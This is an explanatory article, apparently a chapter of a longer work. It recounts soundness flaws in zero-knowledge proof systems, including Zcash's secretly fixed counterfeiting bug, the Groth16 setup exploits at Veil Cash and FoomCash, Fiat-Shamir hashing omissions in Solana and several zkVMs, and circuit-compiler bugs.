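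Parno, who had helped to design Pinocchio, demonstrated the fault on libsnark, the designers' own software. When the first input of the test circuit is 1, its output should be the product of the other two inputs, a and b. The shortened check combined a and b into a single number, 3a + 4b. The pairs (2, 10), whose product is 20, and (10, 4), whose product is 40, both give 46, so the verifier accepted a proof that 10 times 4 is 20. Parno had switched off one optimisation for this test, but libsnark accepted a different false claim with it on. The designers repaired libsnark in 2015 by adding equations that keep the inputs separate, although their first written account of the repair was incomplete.

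Parno's note also prints Pinocchio and BCTV14 side by side, and the BCTV14 column includes the surplus elements. The note is about the other fault and doesn't comment on them. Parno was one of the people best placed to notice the problem, but nobody pointed it out for nearly three more years.

Auditors also examined Zcash before the launch. Electric Coin Company's *Audit results* reports that NCC Group found various coding errors and a way to tamper with the software's proving and verifying keys, but nothing critical that would undermine the integrity of the blockchain. Auditors who compare code with a published construction are unlikely to find a mistake in the construction itself.

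Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, who have since worked on formal security proofs for ceremonies, attribute the flaw to "a small typo" in the BCTV14 paper. A typo may have introduced the flaw, but it probably survived because BCTV14 had no full security proof. Such a proof has to account for everything an attacker can see, including each public parameter, so anyone writing one would probably have got stuck on the surplus elements. Gabizon supplied a proof in 2019. It holds only if those elements are left out and the circuit's polynomials meet a further condition, and it assumes an idealised model that limits attackers to the standard operations on disguised numbers.

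### Eight months of silence

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash Company, found the flaw on 1 March 2018 while preparing a talk for a conference in Curaçao. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reports that only four people knew of the flaw until it was fixed: Gabizon, the cryptographer Sean Bowe, the chief executive Zooko Wilcox and Wilcox's brother Nathan. According to Sophos, they didn't even tell the company's director of security.

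A forger needed the ceremony transcript, which had been online for well over a year, so the team deliberately took it down. In its own disclosure, quoted by Sophos, the company admitted to a "cover story that the transcript was missing due to accidental deletion". In the forum thread of late 2018, a company developer had written that the transcript "was deleted or cleared out earlier this year" and apologised for the delay in restoring it. *The infinite inflation glitch* still describes the deletion as accidental. The team later rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs.

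The repair was part of Sapling, an upgrade the company had already planned. Sapling replaced the BCTV14 proof system with Groth16, whose parameters came from a new and much larger ceremony. The upgrade took effect on 28 October 2018, and nobody outside the group of four appears to have known that it fixed a vulnerability.

Other currencies had copied Zcash's code along with its parameters. On 13 November the company sent encrypted warnings to two of them, Komodo and Horizen, without fully explaining the flaw. It set a 90-day deadline for publication and made the flaw public on 5 February 2019. By then both projects had repaired their software. Bitcoin Private, a smaller currency worth about $18 million, had received no warning and was apparently still vulnerable.

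### Was the secrecy justified?

Neha Narula of MIT's Digital Currency Initiative told Hackett that anyone who learns of a bug like this can make money from it anonymously. Forged coins would have looked like any others, so a leak could have led to damage that nobody could trace or reverse. The flaw was also harder to fix quickly than the Orchard bug, which developers fixed and disclosed within a week in 2026. The surplus elements were already public and nobody could recall the copies, so Zcash needed parameters made from new secrets, which meant another ceremony. The team could have shut Sprout down in the meantime, but users would have lost access to their coins for months, and attackers would have learned from the shutdown where to look in Komodo and Horizen. The Hacker News (2019) lists Edward Snowden among those who praised the team's handling of the flaw.

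MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company's covert bug fix has confusing legal implications* (2019) described the secrecy as more shocking than the flaw, because a handful of employees had kept the flaw to themselves for eight months. During that time, people kept buying and accepting coins without knowing that someone could be forging them. The four employees who knew could have forged coins themselves, and nobody else was in a position to watch them. People use systems like Zcash partly to avoid having to trust a company in this way.

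The company was probably right to keep quiet until 28 October, because an early announcement would have put the users it informed at risk. Its cover story is harder to defend, because it had published the transcript so that outsiders could check the parameters without having to trust the company, and then removed the transcript and gave a false reason. Refusing to explain would have been more honest, but it might have attracted the attention that the team was trying to avoid.

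The other currencies, Komodo and Horizen, stayed exposed for more than eight months without knowing it, and the company warned them only once its own coin was safe. Wilcox said the team didn't want to tell more parties until most of the money at risk was protected. This approach minimises the expected loss overall but leaves the smallest projects exposed for longest.

The company also seems to have put the transcript back online too early. The forum thread announcing its return dates from the last weeks of 2018, and Horizen finished the upgrade that fixed the problem by 18 January 2019. Unless Horizen had taken some earlier precaution, people may have been able to download the surplus elements again while its users were still at risk.

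### Evidence that nobody forged coins

The company said it believed nobody had exploited the flaw but couldn't be certain. One reason it gave was that few people had the expertise to find the mistake. This is some evidence, as it was for Orchard, but the BCTV14 paper had been public for about four years, and an attacker could have found the mistake just by comparing the paper's parameters with Pinocchio's.

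The company also searched the blockchain. In a passage that The Hacker News quotes, it wrote that an attack "might leave a specific kind of footprint" and that it had found none. This is limited evidence, since a forger could perhaps have avoided leaving one. Wilcox added that the team had seen no unusually large transfers, which would rule out a forger who moved large sums at once, but not one who moved small amounts over time.

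The team had also monitored the number of coins in the shielded pool. A participant in *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the forum discussion that followed the disclosure, put Sprout's balance at about 200,000 ZEC. A positive balance is weak evidence against counterfeiting, just as the turnstile count was for Orchard.

The best evidence against forgery is the transcript's limited circulation. Anyone who could construct a dishonest proof could exploit Orchard's flaw, but a Sprout forger also needed the transcript, which was a large file. The company believed that few people had downloaded it, and when its developers later looked for a surviving copy, they found nobody who had kept one. An attacker with a copy would probably not have come forward, but this evidence doesn't depend on guessing how clever unknown attackers were. Andrew Miller, a board member of the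 Zcash Foundation, credited luck, and Sophos quotes Miller as explaining that the risk would have been much higher if the team had done a better job of distributing the transcript.

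## Veil Cash and FoomCash, 2026: a setup step that was never run

In 2018, Zcash replaced BCTV14 with Groth16, a proof system named after the cryptographer Jens Groth and the year 2016. Groth16 proofs are only 128 bytes, and many applications on the Ethereum blockchain rely on them. In February 2026, people emptied two of these applications, Veil Cash and FoomCash, using proofs of false claims. The developers had never run the last part of the setup, so forging these proofs didn't require a missing constraint or a leaked secret.

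### Two phases and one equation

The first phase of a Groth16 setup, often called Powers of Tau, produces general parameters that work for any circuit up to a certain size, so a project can reuse existing ones. iden3's *snarkjs*, the guide to a popular tool for making and checking proofs, links to files from a ceremony with 54 contributions, and the largest file supports about 268 million constraints. The second phase adapts the general parameters to one circuit, so every project has to run its own. It produces a proving key for making proofs and a verification key for checking them. In both phases, participants take turns mixing in secret random numbers, as they did for Sprout.

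A Groth16 proof consists of three points on elliptic curves, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The verifier calculates another point, $X$, from the public claim, which for a withdrawal includes the recipient and the nullifier. It then checks a single equation:

$$e(A, B) = e(\alpha, \beta) \cdot e(X, \gamma) \cdot e(C, \delta)$$

The Greek letters alpha, beta, gamma and delta stand for fixed points from the verification key. Each point hides a number, just as 6 hid the secret 5 in the small ceremony above. The function $e$, called a pairing, multiplies the numbers behind two points without revealing them. Multiplying two pairings adds the hidden results. So the product of the numbers behind $A$ and $B$ must equal the sum of three terms: a constant from the setup, a term for the public claim and a term for the prover's point $C$.

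Gamma and delta keep the last two terms apart. The prover chooses $C$, but doesn't know how delta relates to gamma, so they can't work out how to change $C$ to make up for a false claim. If gamma and delta are equal, the two terms merge:

$$e(X, \gamma) \cdot e(C, \gamma) = e(X + C, \gamma)$$

The verifier then checks only the sum of the numbers behind $X$ and $C$. If they are 4 and 9, the sum is 13, but 6 and 7 also give 13. The equation no longer ties the proof to the claim, so the system isn't sound. The surplus elements in Sprout's parameters had broken a similar separation between the claim and the prover's part.

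Randomizing delta alone is enough, because only the relation between gamma and delta has to stay secret. In the snarkjs code quoted in zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, a contribution multiplies delta by a secret number and leaves gamma at its public starting value. *The Unfinished Proof*, an article on Rekt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency hacks, says that both must be random, which is stricter than necessary.

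### Two verifiers with the starting values

Phase two in snarkjs begins with a key that has no contributions. Gamma and delta both start as the curve's generator, a publicly known point. The developer is then supposed to run `zkey contribute` and type some random text, which gives delta a new value. Right after the instruction for creating the starting key, the snarkjs guide warns, "Do not use this zkey in production, as it's not safe," but Veil Cash and FoomCash both used it.

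Veil Cash ran privacy pools on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Users of the pool that the attacker emptied deposited 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's coin) at a time. They could later withdraw it to another address by proving that they had made one of the deposits, without revealing which. On 20 or 21 February, according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks cryptocurrency projects, someone made 29 withdrawals without having deposited anything. They took the pool's whole balance of 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,700, in a single transaction. The nullifiers were plainly invented, since they all began with "dead".

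Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that the security firm Decurity then moved 2.025 ETH out of Veil Cash's other pools and gave it back to the project. The person who had taken the 2.9 ETH also returned it, without explaining why. zkSecurity's summary of the incident mentions 5 ETH, which is probably the two amounts combined.

By then a full description of the flaw was online. On 26 February, two parties exploited the flaw in FoomCash, a lottery with contracts on Base and Ethereum. One was duha, a member of zkSecurity's team, who took almost all the lottery's tokens on Base, then worth about $500,000. FoomCash had been offering those tokens since June 2025 as a prize to anyone whose code could take them. The other, Decurity, emptied the Ethereum contract to keep a thief from doing so first. FoomCash demanded 90 percent of duha's winnings back, but dropped the demand after a few days of public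 argument.

Estimates of the total run from about $1.4 million, in zkSecurity's article, to $2.26 million, in Rekt's. They differ mainly in how they price the tokens, called FOOM. zkSecurity and Rekt agree that about 24.3 trillion left the contracts, with 19.7 trillion of these on Ethereum. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) values the Ethereum tokens at a little over $1.3 million and the Base tokens at $316,000, which is nearly the same price per token on both chains. Rekt's total matches the final settlement:

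| Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|
| Decurity returned to FoomCash | $1,840,000 |
| FoomCash paid Decurity as a fee | $100,000 |
| duha kept as the prize | $320,000 |
| Total | $2,260,000 |

The larger figure better reflects what the parties settled, although it is based on a FOOM price about 40 percent higher on Ethereum than on Base. FoomCash said that Decurity had returned 90 percent of the Ethereum funds, but by these figures it was nearly 95 percent. The project lost about $420,000, but no thief got any of the money.

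zkSecurity called these the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Rekt describes an earlier one, at Tornado Cash, the privacy service whose code Veil Cash had copied. In 2019, its developers discovered that a library circuit used `=` where it needed `<==`, which left a value unconstrained. They exploited the flaw themselves before anyone else could.

### Why testing didn't show the fault

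Honest withdrawals worked normally. The proving and verification keys came from the same unfinished file, so they matched, and a proof of a real deposit satisfied the verification equation as it would have after a full ceremony.

Simple tests with bad proofs would have missed the fault too. If a tester changes the recipient in a valid proof's public claim, the total $X + C$ changes, the two sides of the equation no longer match and the verifier rejects the proof. The false witnesses from *Lie to Me* wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because they test for missing constraints and the attack didn't depend on one in either circuit. A tester would have had to build a proof specifically for a key with this defect, and anyone who thought of doing that could have checked the key directly.

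Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash, but the verifier contract was out of scope. FoomCash had no public audit. zkSecurity's first thought was that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, because clients often don't share their deployment details. The firm now plans to insist on reviewing deployment scripts.

The mathematics of Groth16 did not cause the failure, but a component often used with it has since come into question. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports a 6 December warning that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by Tornado Cash and similar privacy apps. Veil Cash and FoomCash used the same elliptic curve as Tornado Cash, BN254, so the warning probably applies to their design too. If it does, finishing the setup would have protected them in February but would not be enough now.

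### What raised the alarm

Unlike a double-spend inside Orchard, the withdrawals from Veil Cash and FoomCash went to public addresses, and anyone could watch the balances fall to almost nothing. Security firms diagnosed the problem at FoomCash the same day.

They noticed because the people exploiting the flaw took everything at once. A single forged withdrawal of 0.1 ETH from Veil Cash would have looked like any customer's. As with Zcash's turnstile, no one would have discovered the shortage until the last depositor tried to withdraw, perhaps months later.

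Both verifiers were public contracts, so anyone could have spotted the faulty key much earlier by reading them and seeing that gamma and delta were identical. Yet nobody exploited the flaw in FoomCash for eight months, until someone had published a worked example from Veil Cash. This bears on the argument that nobody exploited the Zcash flaws because they were so hard to find. FoomCash shows that an easy flaw can also survive for a long time, even with a large reward for exploiting it, so survival is weak evidence that a flaw is hard to find. But it also shows that a profitable flaw can go unused, which slightly favours the Zcash developers' conclusion that nobody had exploited theirs. Neither inference is very strong, because far more experts had studied Zcash than FoomCash.

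After the incidents, the security company Dedaub searched many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for contracts that stored the same curve point twice. It found a few more Groth16 verifiers with the fault, but none held significant funds or had much recent activity. zkSecurity found the faulty pattern in several public code repositories, including a teaching version of Tornado Cash that 248 users had starred. A developer who copied that code could copy the bad key too.

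### Why the tool accepted an unfinished key

snarkjs has good reasons to create the starting key. Each contributor to phase two takes the previous key and returns a modified one, so the first contributor needs something to modify. Starting from a public value also means that outsiders can check the whole chain of contributions without having to trust whoever began it. Developers who are only trying out a circuit may be glad to skip the ceremony as well.

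The tool will still export a verifier from that key, and the verifier can then be used with real money. The key file records the phase two contributions, so the software could detect that there are none. But the tool stores an unfinished key in the same format as a finished one, and the later commands accept both. The only safeguard was a sentence in the guide, which a developer who copies commands from somewhere else may never see.

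A developer who had learned snarkjs with PLONK could easily make this mistake in good faith. PLONK and FFLONK, which snarkjs also supports, don't need a ceremony for each circuit. Their `setup` command produces a key that is ready to use, and the guide tells readers to skip the contribution steps. Groth16 has a command of the same name that produces the same type of file, but that file isn't safe until the contribution steps are done.

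In March 2026, a contributor proposed making snarkjs compare gamma with delta. If they were equal, exporting the verification key would fail with a message telling the developer to make a contribution first. The verify command would also reject every proof checked with such a key. An automated code reviewer pointed out that the proposal didn't include a test for the new check.

No release had included the change by May, when DepScope, a site that rates software packages, still dated the latest update to 12 January. It listed no known vulnerabilities and rated the package safe to use. That assessment is defensible if a vulnerability means software that departs from its documentation, but it wouldn't have helped FoomCash. In July, iden3's guide still relied on the written warning. A shortage of maintainers may partly explain the delay. In January, Snyk's *snarkjs vulnerabilities* showed 55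 open proposals and one maintainer for the package, which had about 14,000 downloads a week.

The proposed check would have stopped both projects from exporting their keys with the updated tool. It can't repair a verifier that is already on a blockchain, and it would accept a key whose only contributor had kept their secret number. It would also miss a different unsafe default. *zokrate setup* describes this default in ZoKrates, another toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs. ZoKrates used to draw the random numbers for its setup from a generator with a fixed seed, which produces the same sequence every time, so anyone with the source code could have recomputed the toxic waste. Gamma and delta would still have been different and looked random, so the check would have passed them. The ZoKrates developers fixed the problem after someone reported it.

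## Solana and six zkVMs, 2025 and 2026: verifiers that did not bind the whole claim

The unfinished keys at Veil Cash and FoomCash let a proof pass verification without supporting its claim. Faulty verifier code can do the same even when the keys are good. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such faults in Solana, a major blockchain, and in six zkVMs. In most cases, the developers had left a value out of a hash.

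### Why the question has to come last

In an interactive proof, the prover sends some values, the verifier asks a random question about them, and the prover answers. The prover must choose the values before seeing the question, like a student who must hand in the whole problem set before the teacher picks which problem to mark.

Suppose a proof has to satisfy two equations, and the numbers again run from 0 to 12. Call the error in one equation $x$ and the error in the other $y$, so that an honest proof has $x = 0$ and $y = 0$. Real proofs involve many more equations, and verifiers often combine them to save work. Here the verifier picks a random number $r$ and checks only that

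$$x + r \cdot y = 0$$

A false proof with $x = 3$ and $y = 1$ passes only if $r$ is 10. Every other false proof also passes for at most one of the thirteen values of $r$. Real systems choose $r$ from so many values that a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

A blockchain can't exchange messages with every prover. The Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, removes the need to. The prover computes $r$ by hashing the transcript, the record of everything sent so far, and the verifier later repeats the calculation. Changing any value in the transcript changes $r$ unpredictably. A cheating prover can keep changing values in the hope of getting a favorable $r$, which would soon work if $r$ had only thirteen possible values but is hopeless with the number that real systems use.

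Now suppose the developer forgets to hash the value that determines $y$. The prover picks $x = 3$, and the hash gives, say, $r = 4$. The prover can still choose $y$, so it solves $3 + 4y = 0$ and gets $y = 9$, because 3 + 36 = 39 = 3 × 13. Both equations are wrong, yet the proof passes every time. Honest users don't notice the bug, because $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ pass the check for every $r$. Cryptographers call a value bound if it is hashed before the hash produces any question that the value could help to answer.

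### Solana's private patch

Solana's confidential transfers hide how much people pay. The network stores balances encrypted under a scheme that lets anyone add or subtract them without decrypting them. Validators, the computers that run the network, can subtract an encrypted 30 from an encrypted 100 and store an encrypted 70. But they can't see whether the sender had 30 to spend, so the sender supplies zero-knowledge proofs that the amount is correctly encrypted and that the remaining balance isn't negative. The ZK ElGamal Proof program, part of the validators' software, checks these proofs.

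On 16 April 2025, a researcher who goes by LonelySloth reported that the program would accept forged proofs and attached a working demonstration. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* explains that the code had left "some algebraic components" out of the hash. An attacker could have minted unlimited confidential tokens or withdrawn them from any account, but other kinds of token were safe.

Solana's engineers wrote a patch, and three security firms, Asymmetric Research, Neodyme and OtterSec, reviewed it. On the evening of 17 April, UTC, the foundation began sending it privately to validators. About five hours later, the engineers found a similar fault in another part of the code and had to prepare a second patch. By 20:00 on 18 April, validators with a supermajority of the network's voting power had adopted the fix, and the public announcement came an hour later.

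Blockworks' *Solana says zero-knowledge proofs were root of mid-April bug* describes how the organisers contacted validators across a mix of platforms and shared a hash to prove that the messages were genuine. One person involved defended private patching as established practice on other blockchains and in other software projects. The article still calls it a "pretty messy way to coordinate emergency software updates" for a network meant to carry much of the world's finance. Publishing the corrected code first would have carried the same risk as at Orchard, but validators had to install the private patch largely on trust, and an impostor who learned to imitate the process could have sent them malicious code.

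### A challenge that the prover chose

On 10 June, less than eight weeks after LonelySloth's report, a member of zkSecurity reported another way to forge proofs. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* traces the bug to the proof that a sender has paid the right fee.

A token can charge a percentage of each transfer, up to a cap. With a rate of 1 percent and a cap of 2, a transfer of 50 has a fee of 1, because fees round up, and a transfer of 300 has a fee of 2. Knowing that a sender paid the cap would reveal something about the amount, so the sender proves that the fee is either the correct percentage or the cap, without revealing which.

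In an either-or proof like this, the verifier's question is a number called a challenge, which the prover splits into two parts, one for each alternative. If the challenge is 9, the prover might use 4 for the cap and 5 for the percentage. The prover can fake one alternative by choosing its part in advance. The challenge then fixes the other part, so the prover has to prove the other alternative honestly. The proof therefore contains a number that is called a challenge but that the prover chose.

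After receiving this number, Solana's verifier computed another random number and used it to combine several equations into one check, like $r$ in the small example. But the code never hashed the prover's part of the challenge, so a dishonest prover could choose that part after learning how the verifier would combine the equations. A one-line fix added the missing value to the hash.

A forger could have paid no fee, or entered a false fee that created or destroyed tokens. According to the Solana Foundation's second *Post Mortem* (2025), engineers patched the code and also turned off confidential transfers on 11 June because this was the second such report, and validators disabled the whole proof program on 19 June.

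The foundation knows of no exploitation of either bug. zkSecurity says any abuse of the fee flaw would have been detectable, because the receiver and the authority that collects the fees can both decrypt the amounts. Orchard's investigators had no comparable way to detect abuse. Even so, someone who isn't part of the fraud has to check the amounts. The lack of targets is probably more reassuring. Several dollar-backed coins, including PayPal's PYUSD, had set up confidential transfers but hadn't opened them to customers, and in June the foundation put the real value moving through the feature at zero. It described use as "still extremely low", so there was presumably little to steal in April either.

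### Why the April review missed it

The three firms had reviewed an emergency patch over about two days. The engineers looked beyond the reported fault and found a similar one within hours, but neither of the foundation's accounts mentions a new audit of the whole program between April and June. An audit before April had also missed the faults.

The missing value was probably harder to notice because it was called a challenge. zkSecurity's rule for avoiding these bugs is to "hash everything the prover sends", but a reviewer applying that rule might skip a challenge, because challenges normally come from the verifier and don't need to be hashed back in. A reviewer who ignored the names and checked that the hash included each number in the proof would have been more likely to find the bug.

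The April patch also left a fragile design in place. zkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers* (2025), an audit that came after both bugs, noted that using hashes to combine the verifier's checks had "already been the source of two bugs", presumably these two, for "debatable speed gains". It suggested that Solana reconsider combining the checks. A verifier that tests $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ separately doesn't need $r$, so it can't have a bug in which something was left out of the hash used to compute $r$.

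That audit took four weeks and found no serious vulnerabilities. Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) reports on a public contest that ran from 21 August to 23 September and lists nothing above low severity. The organisers had specifically asked entrants to check whether the code hashed every necessary component. Least Authority also audited the feature. Solana Compass' *Confidential transfers return to Solana mainnet after year-long security pause* reports that the whole shutdown lasted thirteen months.

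The zkSecurity auditors did find a risk for other developers. Solana had divided the checking among three pieces of software. None of the functions that verify proofs handled Fiat-Shamir correctly on its own, and they were safe only because the other pieces supplied what was missing. So a programmer who reused one of these functions elsewhere could reintroduce the bug without changing the function's code.

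### Six systems with the same omission

OtterSec, one of the firms that had reviewed Solana's April patch, later found this kind of fault in six other projects. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) calls them all zkVMs, although it acknowledges that some don't hide the prover's data, and at least two are proof systems for circuits. The firm's researchers read each verifier's code to check whether it hashed each value before computing the random questions meant to test that value.

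| System | Values the code failed to bind | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt (a16z) | Claimed results of intermediate sums | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's total in a cross-check between components | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M (Kakarot Labs) | The program's public data, including its output and final state | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
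| Ceno (Scroll) | Totals used to check memory and table look-ups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Expander (Polyhedra) | Public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |

In Jolt, Nexus and Ceno, the unbound values were part of the prover's argument. A zkVM usually splits a program's run into pieces, such as arithmetic and memory, and checks that the pieces agree. In Nexus, for example, each component reports a total, and the totals must add up to zero because anything one component sends should be received by another. The verifier checked the sum, but a prover could adjust the totals after learning the questions, so a sum of zero no longer showed that the components' computations were correct.

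In the other three systems, the code failed to bind the claim itself. Binius64's verifier reduces all the public inputs and outputs to one 128-bit number by evaluating them at a random point. A prover who knows the point beforehand can find other inputs and outputs that give the same number, and the verifier can't tell them apart. Parno had found the same sort of flaw in libsnark.

OtterSec showed how serious this was by producing accepted proofs that programs had found counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2, so no real run of such a program could have found one. On a blockchain, the false output might instead be a million-dollar payment.

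Four of the teams fixed their code within a week of the report. Expander's fix took two to three months, and Ceno's took about four. OtterSec's article is dated 3 March 2026 but lists Ceno's fix as 5 March, so Ceno's flaw may have been public for two days before it was fixed. OtterSec also claimed a $500,000 bounty for the Expander flaw and listed the award as still pending.

Each repair needed only a line or two of code, and specialists had known about the mistake for years. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits named it Frozen Heart after finding it in several implementations. OtterSec offers some explanations for why it recurs. Academic papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol, where the prover obviously has to send its message before it receives the question, and they leave programmers to work out what to hash. A modern zkVM also has many layers, and the programmers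 of each layer may assume that another one does the hashing, as Solana's divided checks illustrate. Hashing takes time, and zkVM developers compete on speed, so they are tempted to skip any value that seems safe to leave out.

As with a missing constraint, neither honest proofs nor random changes to a proof are likely to expose the omission, as OtterSec points out.

One good precaution is to write the verifier so that it can read a value from the proof only through a function that also hashes it. Halo2 works this way, and Binius64 mostly does too. But Binius64's public inputs reached the verifier by another route, so they were not hashed automatically. The precaution protects the contents of the proof, but the programmer still has to remember to hash the claim.

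OtterSec found all six faults by examining "a handful of systems", but doesn't say how many others it found to be sound, so we can't tell from its results what share of zkVMs have this fault. The fact that six independent teams made the same mistake does suggest that the share isn't small.

### SP1 and the sizes stated in a proof

Succinct's zkVM, SP1, had the same problem earlier. GitLab's *GHSA-8m24-3cfx-9fjw* (2024) records that SP1 computed a random challenge without first hashing a running total. A later advisory in the same database describes a bug almost identical to the small example above. The verifier combined many claims using a random coefficient, which the code had computed without first hashing the claims. Lev Soukhanov and Onur Kilic discovered this bug, and the fix went into Plonky3, a library that SP1 uses. Succinct announced in its *SP1 Security Update* that it had frozen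 access to its old verifiers on public blockchains and contacted every customer it knew of.

Succinct disclosed a different kind of flaw on 11 October 2026. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) summarises the company's advisory. An SP1 proof contains tensors, which are tables of numbers, and states each table's dimensions. The verifier accepted these dimensions without checking them against the data. A proof could, for instance, declare a table of three rows and five columns but contain only twelve numbers, and different stages of the verifier could then work from inconsistent data. A malicious prover might have used this to get an invalid computation accepted.

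Careful hashing would not have prevented this, because hashing a false size stops the prover from changing it later but doesn't make it true. Before using the table, version 6.8.1 multiplies the declared dimensions and compares the product with the number of elements stored.

In versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0, the flaw affected certain proofs given directly to Succinct's Rust verifier. Vitalis Salis found it through a bug bounty. The only affected deployment that Succinct could identify was its own Prover Network, which accepts proofs from outsiders. Applications that finished with a Groth16 or Plonk proof were unaffected. However, according to *Native proof verification*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, zkVM companies typically check these proofs on the blockchain using BN254, which is probably the curve at issue in the December warning about Tornado Cash. In Abrams' report of that warning,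 the Ethereum Foundation describes the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets as safe.

Six months earlier, Succinct had fixed a related fault in its recursive verifier, which checks one proof inside another. GCVE's *GHSA-63X8-X938-VX33* (2026) explains that two of the verifier's steps used a table's dimensions, but nothing forced them to use the same values. The recursive verifier could therefore accept a proof that the Rust verifier would have rejected. Comparing the two verifiers' answers could have exposed that fault, but a comparison reveals only cases where they disagree, and the Rust verifier already contained the October flaw.

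SP1 also has machine-checked proofs of part of its design. Reservoir's *SP1 Lean* describes a project that uses Lean to show that SP1's constraints force each processor instruction to give the right result. The October flaw was in the code that verifies proofs, which the project did not cover.

Scroll, the company behind Ceno, received a report of another such flaw on 3 November 2026 and registered a repaired verifier a week later. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) reports that one of Scroll's verifiers on Ethereum allowed someone to reuse a valid proof with new public inputs. A proof for one set of transactions could therefore have approved another, including withdrawals.

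Scroll says that nobody exploited the flaw, and it has better grounds for saying so than most of the other projects. Normally, only an approved prover could submit proofs. Outsiders could do so only after seven days without a finalised batch of transactions, which never happened, so only provers Scroll already trusted could have exploited the flaw.

### When the code hashes everything

All the hashing bugs above came from departing from the Fiat-Shamir recipe. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that a system can follow the recipe exactly and still accept a false claim. The paper studied a standard protocol based on GKR, a method of checking a long calculation layer by layer.

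Security proofs for Fiat-Shamir usually rely on the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a perfectly random function that people can query but nobody can write down as a program. A real hash function is a fairly short program, so the computation a prover makes claims about can include the hash, and can therefore depend on the questions meant to test it. For any hash function, the three researchers could construct such a computation and produce an accepted proof that it gave an output it never gives.

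They could also take any circuit and any desired output, and construct a second circuit for which a proof of that output passes, whether or not the output is correct. The second circuit behaves identically to the first on every input, so running it would not reveal the problem.

In its practical form, the attack requires the attacker to choose or rewrite the circuit, which must have enough layers to compute the proof system's hash. The result concerns one family of protocols, so it doesn't show that every use of Fiat-Shamir is unsafe. The risk is much lower for a user who wants a proof about an ordinary program by a trustworthy author than for one who accepts a program from the prover.

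In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier called the paper exciting as theory but didn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. Researchers had been publishing contrived failures of Fiat-Shamir since 1986, and he considered this one only slightly less contrived. But he accepted that it rules out general proofs that the transform is secure.

The cryptographer Matthew Green was more troubled. In *How to prove false statements?*, a series of posts on the blog Cryptography Engineering, Green wrote that the paper touched on a long-standing worry about the random oracle model. The second post, *How to prove false statements* (2025), warns that such idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". The third post still calls the weaknesses theoretical, but Green expected recursive proofs to matter. A program that verifies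 another proof normally has to compute that proof's hashes, so recursive systems routinely meet one of the attack's strange-looking conditions.

Schneier's judgement fits the record so far, since the failures at Solana, in OtterSec's six systems and in SP1 all came from mistakes in code. Green's concern is harder to fix, because adding a missing value to the hash does not protect against a program that can compute the hash itself. Designers could allow only programs too shallow to do so, but this would hinder recursion, which many zkVMs use to compress long computations into short proofs.

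## Circuit compilers and zkVMs: correct source, wrong equations

In September 2026, someone used a forged withdrawal to take about $1.9 million from the Payy protocol. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) notes that Payy's developers had written a correct circuit. The bug was in the software it relied on: Noir, a language for writing circuits, and Barretenberg, which turns compiled Noir programs into proofs.

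Most developers write a program and rely on a compiler to translate it into equations, so a compiler bug can introduce a vulnerability into a circuit whose source code is correct.

### From a program to equations

*MTZK* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages of a circuit compiler. The compiler parses the source code, checks its types and works out which values depend on private inputs. It then rewrites the program in a simpler intermediate form. Equations can't loop or branch, so the compiler writes out every iteration of each loop, copies each function into the places that call it, and replaces each if-statement with an equation that selects one of two results. An optimiser removes unnecessary work, and a last step encodes what remains as equations over a finite set of numbers.

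Suppose a shop charges 5 for express delivery and 3 for standard delivery. The source code might be `if express { fee = 5 } else { fee = 3 }`. The compiler represents the customer's choice by a number $e$, which is 1 for express and 0 for standard, and produces two constraints:

$$fee = 3 + 2e$$

$$e \cdot (e - 1) = 0$$

The second constraint forces $e$ to be 0 or 1.

The compiler also produces a separate program, the witness generator, which calculates every value in the witness from the prover's inputs. In the process Hochrainer, Isychev and colleagues (2024) describe, the prover combines this witness with the circuit to make a proof. The verifier never runs the witness generator. In the shop example, the generator sets $e$ to 1 or 0 and calculates the fee, and it would do the same without the constraints.

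Optimisers try to delete constraints because each one makes proving slower. According to Xiao and colleagues, checking a constraint inside a zero-knowledge proof takes at least a thousand times as long as checking it directly. Many deletions are harmless, such as removing $2a = 2b + 2$ from a circuit that already requires $a = b + 1$.

Deleting $e \cdot (e - 1) = 0$ is a mistake, but no honest run will reveal it, because values that satisfied both equations also satisfy the one that is left. If the numbers run from 0 to 12 again, a dishonest customer can now choose $e = 12$ and get a fee of 3 + 24 = 27, which wraps round to 1, a fee the shop's program never charges.

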